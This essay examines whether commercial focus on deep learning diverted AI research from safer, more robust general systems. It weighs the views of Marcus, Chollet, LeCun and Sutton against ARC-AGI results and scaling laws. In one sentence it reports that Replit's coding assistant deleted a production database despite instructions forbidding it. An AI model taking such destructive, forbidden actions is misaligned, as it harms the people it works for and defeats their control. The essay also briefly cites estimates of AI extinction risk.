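# Whether Commercial Focus on Narrow Deep-Learning Systems Diverts AI Research from Safe, Robust General Systems

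## What the complaint says and the terms needed to judge it

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. It has dominated artificial intelligence research since the mid-2010s. Since about 2018, a number of researchers have objected that commercial focus on deep learning takes research away from safer and more robust general AI (the diversion claim). Defenders answer that the same methods, scaled up with more data and computing power, produced the general systems that the critics thought out of reach. A third group thinks that systems built for a single task are a safer goal anyway.

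### Deep learning and its first commercial uses

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a number called a weight, which sets the connection's strength. To classify a photograph, the network takes in the pixel values, each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for every possible label. At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too. Engineers feed in a photograph that a person has labelled "dog" and measure how far the scores are from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes over a million photographs, the network can label new ones.

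Nobody writes the rules a trained network uses to recognise a dog. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, purely through the adjustments made in training. This makes the method very convenient, but it also causes the main worry about it, because training reduces error on examples like those in the training set without determining what the network will do with anything else. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) conceded in *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the Turing Award they won for work on such networks, that it is unrealistic to assume real cases will come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

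Backpropagation became well known in the 1980s, but for a long time afterwards neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history from the Computer History Museum, writes that they lacked large collections of data, which the web eventually supplied, and cheap parallel computation, which came from graphics chips. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, combined the two in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, then graduate students in Toronto, built it with their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, and Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two graphics cards at his parents' house. In that year's competition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, it almost halved the error rate for recognising a thousand classes of object. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks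 before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

Companies moved just as fast. By 2012 Google was already using a deep network to improve voice search on Android phones, and it later bought the company that the three makers of AlexNet had founded. The heaviest commercial use, recommendation, was less visible. *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019) found that recommendation models took up to 79% of the computing used to run neural networks in one of Facebook's data centres. Such a model takes in facts about a user and a post and outputs one number, the predicted click rate, and the posts with the highest numbers appear first. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) also lists the models for ranking and click prediction, in the News Feed and in search, among the company's most important.

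So the typical commercial deep-learning system, at the time of the first complaints, performed a single task a very large number of times. Gupta and colleagues also remarked that recommendation had received little research attention relative to the computing it used. They were writing mainly about hardware design, but their remark fits poorly with the simple view that researchers work on whatever earns the most.

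### The "resource curse"

In 2018 the misgivings reached the New York Times in Lohr's *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?* (Lohr, 2018), which the Las Vegas Sun (2018) reprinted. Lohr reported that deep learning had succeeded largely in fields with huge data sets and well-defined tasks, such as labelling images or turning speech into text. Some funders were also backing research on common sense. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, had announced $125 million over three years, largely for this research, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had proposed a program of about $60 million on the same problem.

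A year later, *A reality check for AI hubris*, an article on the news site Axios, described the complaint as a fear among some prominent researchers of a new sort of "resource curse". Economists use that phrase for countries where oil or mineral wealth holds back other industries. In the analogy, deep learning is the oil. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, told Axios that the field had become a little too focused on deep learning and was leaving other things unexplored. Yoshua Bengio said that he and his fellow pioneers were telling young researchers not to take their words as gospel. Oren Etzioni, the Allen Institute's chief executive, had warned in 2018 that too much money and talent was going into deep learning, but this time he said that the data so far pointed to continuing success and that nobody could tell how far it would go.

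The complaint hardly mentions safety. The critics found common sense missing, and Axios presented this as a more elementary problem than the runaway superintelligence that Elon Musk and others had warned of. The critics feared that a breakthrough would come late, or never, because too few people had been looking for it. They did not expect a sudden collapse, and Domingos thought deep learning alone might drive another twenty years of advances.

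Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, is the most persistent of the critics. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued that people should not trust an AI system unless they can count on it to behave reliably, and that reliability would require hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He added that reliability is only one of many prerequisites for trust. If he is right, neglecting hybrid research holds back safety as well as progress.

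### Narrow, general, reliable, robust, safe

Engineers build a narrow system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically built for. The difference is a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to related jobs such as predicting how proteins interact. A biochemist could reasonably accept that classification, but people outside the field would consider AlphaFold 3 narrow.

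"Narrow" can also describe a research field in which most people pursue a few methods, and the two senses are often confused. A field's narrowness doesn't determine the range of tasks its systems can do. Researchers using dozens of rival methods could produce only chess programs and spam filters, and researchers using a single method could produce a system that does nearly everything. In 2018 the systems were narrow and the field seemed to be narrowing, so critics could switch between the two senses with little objection, but they no longer can.

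Reliability means behaving correctly and consistently each time in ordinary use, and not just on average. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a text from the American standards institute, uses an engineering definition: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The difference from average accuracy shows up clearly in a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps by using tools. Run an agent several times on each of T tasks, and let p be its success rate on a given task. Its outcome consistency is then

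C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

with the sum running over the tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Every p is 1 or 0, every term in the sum is 1, and C is 1. Another agent succeeds on half of its attempts at every task, so every p is ½ and C is 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%. The owner of the consistent agent can learn which jobs to give it, while the owner of the other tosses a coin every time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that a test of an agent should cover everything it does in the course of a task, and not only the final result.

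Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs differ from the training data or when an adversary chooses them. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy under some disturbance by accuracy under normal conditions, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their instructions scores 0.75. They leave out adversaries, though much of the early evidence against deep learning involved deliberate tampering. For example, the 2018 article in the Las Vegas Sun mentions altered pixels that led software to mistake a turtle for a rifle. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving *safely* in a wide range of circumstances. This makes robust systems safer by definition, but the two sides disagree about whether more robust systems would be safer.

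Safety means not causing serious harm, which requires acceptable goals and sound deployment as well as reliability. A recommendation model could predict clicks faultlessly for years and still do damage if clicks were the wrong goal. Severity also matters. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as one minus the product of the probability that an agent violates a constraint and the average severity of its violations. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

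### Four claims in one

With these terms in hand, the diversion claim comes apart into four assertions:

1. AI research concentrates on one family of methods.
2. Commercial interest caused the concentration.
3. The neglected methods would give more robust and safer general systems.
4. The outlook for safety is therefore worse than it would otherwise have been.

Someone can accept that research has concentrated on deep learning but deny that commerce caused it. The events of 2012 give this position some support. AlexNet was developed at a university and in a bedroom, and Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that computer-vision researchers dropped their hand-engineered methods because the evidence for neural networks was incontrovertible. The three are not neutral witnesses, but in image recognition the striking result did come before most of the corporate money. This explains how the concentration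 began, but not why it has continued. Salaries and computing budgets may have kept researchers in the field long after the original reason stopped being persuasive.

Commercial focus might also have caused research to concentrate on deep learning even if the neglected methods deserve their neglect. History is a poor guide to whether they do. AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s, as Hsu recounts, and this turned out to be a mistake, but it does not follow that the next rejected method will succeed as AlexNet did.

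The weakest step in the argument is the "therefore" in the last assertion. Even if hybrid systems would be safer, neglecting them might not have made the outlook worse. For example, they might not have been ready in time to replace the systems that companies were bound to build anyway, or safety researchers might benefit from all studying the same kind of machine. The outlook might also be bad for reasons that have little to do with the choice of method, such as haste in releasing products, so a person can be alarmed about AI and still think the diversion claim is false.

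### How the target moved

In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus described deep learning, in its main uses, as essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns. This was a fair description of AlexNet or a click predictor. The other celebrated systems of the period played games, and they generally needed new training for each new game.

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. This needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answers, so the training data can include much of the internet. Further training then usually teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, divided the field's recent history into two periods in an interview summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The first was an age of research from 2012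 to 2020, and the second was an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, when progress came from adding data and computation to a known recipe. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the age of scaling. As of December 2026, language models write most of the code at the leading laboratories and prove theorems that mathematicians had left open. Their abilities are still uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

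Deep learning is no longer limited to narrow tasks, so that part of the old complaint no longer holds. Nor are companies drawing effort away from general AI as such. They are now its main builders, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Critics can still say that commerce diverts research from *safer* general systems, but they must then compare a general system that exists with one that does not, which is much harder than comparing a click predictor with a child, as the old complaint did.

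The charge of concentration still holds for the scaling recipe within deep learning. "Scaling sucked out all the air in the room," Sutskever said in the same interview, as The Decoder reported, because the recipe worked so dependably that every company followed it. Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, doesn't object to neural networks. He objects to how many companies followed one recipe for building them, which a count of researchers using neural networks wouldn't measure.

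The complaint about commercial incentives also still applies, though the incentives have changed. Facebook could profit from predicting clicks without building anything general. A company that sells AI agents is selling their ability to do many kinds of tasks, and a customer who plans to let an agent handle its accounts has good reason to pay more for one that makes no mistakes. The market therefore rewards at least some reliability, which the 2018 complaint omitted. It less obviously rewards preventing harm to people who are not customers.

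The argument for the neglected methods needs restating because deep-learning systems now fail in different ways. When a classifier fails, it mislabels a photograph. Rabanser and colleagues list among the failures of agents a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A hybrid alternative would have to avoid such errors while remaining about as useful as the system it replaced. That comparison is now harder to make because developers routinely connect language models to search engines and conventional software.

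The complaint's assertion about the outlook for safety has changed the most. In 2019 the worry was that AI would stall, so every success of deep learning counted against the critics. The worry now is that capability has outrun reliability, so a new success makes the complaint more pressing unless reliability improves with it.

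## The case that AI research took too narrow a path

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus made the fullest early version of the critics' case, listing ten problems with deep learning. He did not want researchers to abandon neural networks, but he objected to treating deep learning as a solution to every problem. He compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful in a toolbox that also holds hammers and wrenches.

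### Ten problems in 2018

Marcus argued that deep learning needed far more data than people do. He made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21, and anyone who reads the definition can say at once whether a friend has one. Networks of the time could not learn from a definition and did best with thousands or millions of examples. Their designers also tended to leave out what people already knew. For example, one network learned how towers of blocks fall by approximating the physics from pixels, without being given Newton's laws.

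About half of the ten problems concern transfer, the use of what a system has learned in a new situation. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained networks to play many Atari games as well as human experts. One was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle, a newer version of DeepMind's system failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions about written passages. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each passage, the mean accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus thought the networks had learned correlations between surface features. In his view, they had no natural way to represent one clause inside another or to tell a cause from a coincidence, so a small surface change could make them fail.

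Another complaint was that neural networks are opaque. A programmer debugging ordinary software can look for a variable with a name such as "last_character_typed", but a network's developers can identify each of its millions of weights only by its position. Marcus was unsure how much this matters in a self-contained system that works, but he thought it could be crucial in a larger system that somebody has to debug. This opacity makes deep learning hard to engineer with. The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou had pointed out that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee. A trained network comes with no comparable guarantee, which also makes the performance of anything built on it uncertain.

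Marcus worried most that AI research would get stuck in something like a local minimum. In training, this is a point where every small change to a model's weights makes it perform worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Researchers would keep refining one family of accessible models because each refinement improved results, and would neglect riskier work that might lead to something more robust. The analogy is a good one because it explains how a field could go wrong without anyone in it acting foolishly, but critics who use it also have to show that a better approach exists.

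### Copying binary numbers

In 1997 Marcus ran an experiment that he was still using in 2020 to explain the transfer problem. The task is to copy a binary number, which means computing the identity function, f(x) = x. In the four-digit version, the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a hidden layer between them. It trains on 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, each paired with itself. Afterwards it correctly copies 1110, 1100 and 0110, which it has never seen, but it returns 1110 when given 1111 and 0010 when given 0011. All the training numbers were even and so ended in 0, and the network puts a 0 at the end of everything. Marcus found the same pattern with a wide variety of settings, including more hidden units and more layers.

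The reason lies in how backpropagation changes a weight. For a weight w on the connection from one unit to another, the change is

Δw = −η × δ × a

Here a is the activity of the sending unit, δ measures how the error depends on the receiving unit, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so a and Δw are both 0 for every weight leaving that input unit, and those weights keep their arbitrary starting values. The correct answer for the last output unit is also always 0, so every correction pushes its output towards 0, and by the end of training it outputs 0 for any input. Learning to copy the other three digits does not change this, because each output unit has its own incoming weights.

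The network's output was consistent with its training data, because two rules fit all four examples: copy every digit, or copy the first three and write 0. People choose the first rule because they assume that every digit works the same way, but an engineer who knew that the wire carrying the last digit was dead would choose the second.

Designers can build the human assumption into a network by using the same weights at every position. Such a network would learn to copy from the first three digits and apply this to the fourth. Convolution, a standard technique in image recognition, uses the same weights across a picture, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves this class of problem, and that results depend heavily on how the engineer represents the numbers. Transformers, the networks behind current language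 models, also apply the same weights at every position in a text. Their training data also includes a great many examples of copying, so 1111 is not novel for them in the way it was for the small network.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the limits of today's models. It does show that a network's behaviour outside its training data depends on assumptions in its design, and that good scores within the range of that data don't reveal those assumptions. For example, Marcus's network would have scored perfectly if tested only on even numbers.

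### Four steps towards robust intelligence

By 2020 the main target of criticism had changed from image classifiers to language models, and Marcus had new terms for the problem. Narrow intelligence, in his sense, cannot adapt to even a modestly different version of its task, such as the same game on a board of another size. *Pointillistic* intelligence works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One image classifier generally recognised school buses but failed to recognise one lying on its side on a snowy road. Robust intelligence applies what it knows to a wide range of problems, systematically and reliably, as an ordinary adult would. This is a much stronger requirement than robustness in the engineers' sense because it also includes generality and reliability.

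Marcus's leading example of pointillism was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a text about clothes left at the dry cleaners and not yet picked up, it continued by placing them "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it put the number of frogs at seventeen. Both answers were the right kind, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus thought that such models would always resemble GPT-2 unless their designers gave them structured internal models of the world. He compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever larger training sets to waiting for a miracle.

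Those failures are now in the past. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in July 2026, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. This progress came from further training in reasoning and the use of tools as well as from larger training sets. Marcus was wrong about how far language models could go. Whether he was also wrong about what they needed is harder to judge, and depends on the four steps he proposed in 2020.

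Marcus began with hybrid architecture. A line of ordinary code such as y = x + 2 works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, because x can stand for any of them. Marcus calls this an operation over a variable, and the copying network lacked it. Such code doesn't learn by itself, so he wanted to combine it with neural networks, which do. Some successful systems had already combined the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used networks to evaluate positions and a conventional search through possible moves, and it played worse without the search.

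The next requirement was knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. A person who understands objects, liquids and containers in general can work out how to pour from a kettle with an unusual spout. The biggest attempt to give a machine such knowledge was CYC, which Doug Lenat started in 1984. People spent thousands of person-years writing common sense in formal logic, and Marcus conceded that most researchers who know of CYC regard it as a failure. He therefore wanted future systems to learn most of what they know, but to start with built-in frameworks for space, time and causality.

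Reasoning would then put the knowledge to use. Marcus's best example was again CYC, which could draw subtle conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* believed and intended, but only after people had translated the plot into logic by hand. Finally, a system needed cognitive models, which are running records of who and what is present in a situation and how each changes. Google's chatbot Meena, then new, had no such record. It named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band and, in its next answer, as its least favourite.

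Nobody in this programme had yet combined reasoning with fluent language at scale. CYC could reason but could not read a play, and GPT-2 wrote fluently but could not reason. Marcus said that a hybrid architecture would be necessary but not sufficient. He objected to the field's priorities, writing that far fewer resources had gone into hybrids than into pure deep learning, and that the time researchers spent on better word prediction might have been spent on cognitive models.

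This is close to a pure statement of the diversion claim, though Marcus blamed academic culture as much as money. A young researcher at a well-known deep-learning laboratory had told him privately that they had wanted for two years to write about symbolic AI but held back for fear of hurting their career. That is one anecdote, and it describes fear of colleagues more than the attraction of a salary. Marcus also responded to Rich Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit computing power always win in the end. He said Sutton's examples came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, where the set of possible problems is fixed.

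### From reliability to safety

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a longer case for this programme in their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). The programme relates to safety through trust, which Marcus thinks depends on reliability. In 2020 he also conjectured that robust intelligence cannot be reached *safely* without hybrid systems, because only symbolic operations were known to handle abstract knowledge reliably.

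One of GPT-2's suggestions for a good way to light a fire was to cover the fuse with a dry cotton ball. A domestic robot that planned its actions with such knowledge could waste hours on a stove, or do worse, and its owner would have trouble predicting when it would fail. Marcus concluded that engineers cannot build a robust system from parts with so little guarantee of reliability.

This argument gives a convincing reason not to trust GPT-2, but a much weaker reason to think that hybrids are the way to safety, which Marcus offered only as a conjecture. He and Davis also recommended ordinary engineering precautions, such as redundancy and specified tolerances. Engineers routinely use these to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and they could apply them to a language model as well as to a hybrid. Better reasoning also would not give a system acceptable goals. A robot with a rich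 causal model of the household would light the stove without trouble, but it could also do more damage if its instructions were bad.

### Chollet's test of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that AI researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. He considered skill alone a poor guide because developers can raise it by adding training data or built-in knowledge. If one program needs a hundred games to reach a given level at chess and another needs a hundred million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, even though they play equally well.

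To test this, he designed puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, that rely on very little prior knowledge. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles manageable, but leading language models did badly on them for years. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that OpenAI had set progress towards general intelligence back by five to ten years. He said its success had caused the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about language models had drawn money and attention away from everything else.

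The results since then are strong evidence against the view that language models cannot do this kind of thing. The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, and that year's competition drew 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the contest, records that the best team reached 24% on the private puzzles. It also argues that the reasoning of the leading models was still limited by how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams had passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Commercial models, which can use much more computing power than the contest allows, scored even higher. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

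The third version, ARC-AGI-3, began in March 2026, and success on it is harder to dismiss as pattern-matching. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

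These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In the foundation's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. With an adapter from the provider, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when the record grows too long. OpenAI had found in July that a setup of this kind tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The gap has remained large for newer models:

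| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |

People playing the games remember what happened a minute ago, so the scores with memory seem fairer for comparing models with people. The standard scores are better for comparing models with each other. Even the lowest of them is far above any model's score in the spring.

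The matter is less settled under Chollet's own definition, which also counts prior experience. Astra learned each game efficiently, in few moves, but it had already trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. The foundation describes general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it treats each version of ARC-AGI as a measure of the remaining gap. The next version, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Critics could fairly complain that the target keeps moving, though the foundation says it always intended to move it.

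Chollet's claim about five to ten lost years now looks implausible, at least as a claim about results. In little more than two years, the approach he blamed for the delay went from failing his puzzles to solving nearly all of them. For the claim to be true, a more open and varied field would have had to do this by about 2020. The complaint about secrecy is better founded, since outsiders can't study how a model like Astra came to learn so quickly.

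### Did the hybrids win after all?

Marcus could reply that the systems that solved the puzzles are hybrids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It uses an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to run several independent agents. Each agent writes a program that might transform the grids correctly, runs it and examines the result. Another agent then revises the candidate answers. A program that rotates a grid works on any grid, even one unlike those the model has seen, which is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus asked for. ARC Prize observed something similar in Astra's reasoning. The model turned an unfamiliar game into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, which comes close to Marcus's description of a cognitive model.

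Case and Danger give the hybrid argument more direct support in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built a purely symbolic program, AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times cheaper than the best entries of 2025. Combined with that year's winning neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either could alone. This suggests that symbolic methods deserved more attention than they got, particularly from anyone who values low cost and human-readable reasoning. But 31.53% is far below 91.25%, and the top entries relied on much more capable networks.

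Marcus was probably right that symbols matter, but his view of where they would come from has much weaker support. He expected researchers would need to build in frameworks for space, time and causality before learning could work properly. Frieder's agents instead start from a language model trained on text and code, and the model writes the symbols itself. Astra arrived at its rules in broadly the same way. The industry seems to have reached a form of hybrid through the approach that Marcus thought would lead away from it.

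The thesis also risks becoming impossible to refute. Marcus argued in 2020 that one cannot tell by inspection whether a network contains the equivalent of symbol manipulation, and that researchers would have to look for a mapping between its parts and symbolic operations. If they found one in a successful network, he would count it as a victory for symbols. That is reasonable as a claim about how minds work, but it doesn't help much in setting research priorities, because researchers could then have reached the right answer by scaling up ordinary neural networks.

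### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, supports neural networks but objects to training them mainly on text. He argues that learning to predict the next word will not lead to an understanding of the physical world. In his view, a machine that acts in that world needs a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the machine's own actions.

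Part of the argument compares how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes in that time as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read. The child can clear a table, but most robots cannot. LeCun infers that the knowledge needed for this is in what children see and do, and that most of it is never written down.

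The comparison is loose because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a gigabyte of sight may contain much less new information than a gigabyte of text. Marcus had already raised a better objection in a 2020 footnote. He doubted that adding perception would fix GPT-2's problems, because blind children develop rich internal models of the world without visual input. Those children still have touch, hearing and movement, so his objection doesn't refute LeCun's wider point about experience, but it does show that the critics differ over the remedy. LeCun wants machines to learn world models from sensory data with new kinds of neural network, whereas Marcus wants explicit symbols and some knowledge built in at the start.

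LeCun has also argued that language models must become unreliable as their answers get longer. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, the probability that an answer of n words stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, P is about 37%. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that errors at different words are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Current models often notice a mistake and go back, and agents like Frieder's test their programs by running them. Models can produce long proofs, which they could not do if the formula described them accurately.

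The objection about the physical world has held up better, because the recent successes provide little evidence against it. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a language model can build a working model of an unfamiliar game, which many critics doubted. But the games are turn-based puzzles on a flat screen, with no friction, weight or liquids.

LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. He says that such systems would be more capable and, as a separate claim, that they would be easier to control. His departure is consistent with Meta having lost interest in anything except language models. But Meta had employed him for twelve years and had paid for much of the early work on world models, so in this case a company funded the neglected approach before moving its money elsewhere.

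### Agreement about the path, disagreement about the danger

People who share a diagnosis of AI's problems can disagree about how much harm to expect. In September 2026, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called on the public to stop using the technology. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and had written that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus thought this admission justified a boycott, though he doubts that AI will cause human extinction. He argued that humans are too widespread, diverse and resilient to be wiped out, and would fight back. He fears smaller catastrophes, from engineered pathogens, wars that begin with disinformation, or attacks on infrastructure. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high", he wrote, using the field's slang for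 the probability of an AI disaster.

Marcus said that the trouble with current machines is that they are too unreliable, not too smart, and that companies are giving them too much power. He wants developers to pause until they can ensure reliability and, failing that, to start again with determinism as the goal. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. He pointed out that no search engine or recommendation engine has ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own.

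This part of the argument doesn't work as it stands. The network that copied binary numbers was deterministic once trained, and it output 1110 every time it was given 1111. Determinism makes errors repeatable and so easier to find, but it doesn't make them rare. Recommendation engines are also an awkward example, since Facebook's have run on deep learning for years. They can only rank posts, which is why they don't hack websites. That supports limiting what systems can do, and it would apply equally to a hybrid agent with internet access.

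Unreliability is also a poor explanation for the harms that Marcus describes elsewhere. *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) lists sexual deepfakes, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking in October. In most of these cases the system does what its user wants. A more reliable model would be better at phishing, so research on reliability could make these harms worse unless something else prevented the misuse.

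Not all of Marcus's forecasts about capability have held up either. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", which is hard to reconcile with the jump on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026. His alarm doesn't depend on that forecast, though.

LeCun, who agrees that language models are the wrong path, told *Fortune* in October 2026 that he had no concern about extinction. He had said in 2024 that before anyone worries about controlling machines smarter than people, someone should have at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. LeCun finds current systems' lack of understanding reassuring, since a system that cannot plan in the physical world is not about to take it over. Marcus thinks the same lack of understanding will lead a machine to make bad decisions with whatever powers people give it.

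## The case for staying with learning at scale

Marcus and LeCun both want researchers to change course. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the field's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on human knowledge. If he is right, the concentration on deep learning may reflect only what researchers have learned from experience.

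### The bitter lesson

The argument begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years of a typical project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in more knowledge of the problem. A little later much more power becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes one that cannot. Sutton supports this with four observations:

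1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Those researchers complained that this was "brute force" and not how people play. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves.

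In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needs much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later did even better with less human knowledge. In computer vision, early researchers designed programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks, which learn their own features, have replaced those programs.

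Speech is the most persuasive of these examples because the method with less built-in knowledge won both rounds. Chess is weaker evidence because IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, wrote much of the 1997 program's knowledge of good positions by hand. Its victory is better evidence that search helps than that built-in knowledge doesn't. Sutton also concedes that vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. These are designers' assumptions of the kind that would have let Marcus's network copy odd numbers. The history therefore supports keeping such assumptions to a minimum, but not removing them entirely.

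Sutton's lesson is also about the long run and gives no date by which learning at scale will overtake built-in knowledge. It is therefore little help to a hospital that needs a dependable system this year. By Sutton's own observation that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, such knowledge would serve the hospital better for now.

Sutton's examples all come from the closed domains that Marcus objected to. Marcus contrasted these with Apollo 13, whose engineers had to improvise an air filter while the astronauts were running out of air, a problem nobody could have practised a million times. He wrote that applying sheer computing power to open-ended domains always produces results too spotty to be reliable. This was a fair description of the evidence in 2020, but it was also a prediction, and language models have since tested it.

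### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's essay contains no equations. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied some in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that actually came next. As long as they chose a suitable model size and had enough data, the loss fell as a power of the computation C:

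L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements, and α was about 0.05. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives:

| Computation | Loss | Typical probability given to the right word |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12% |

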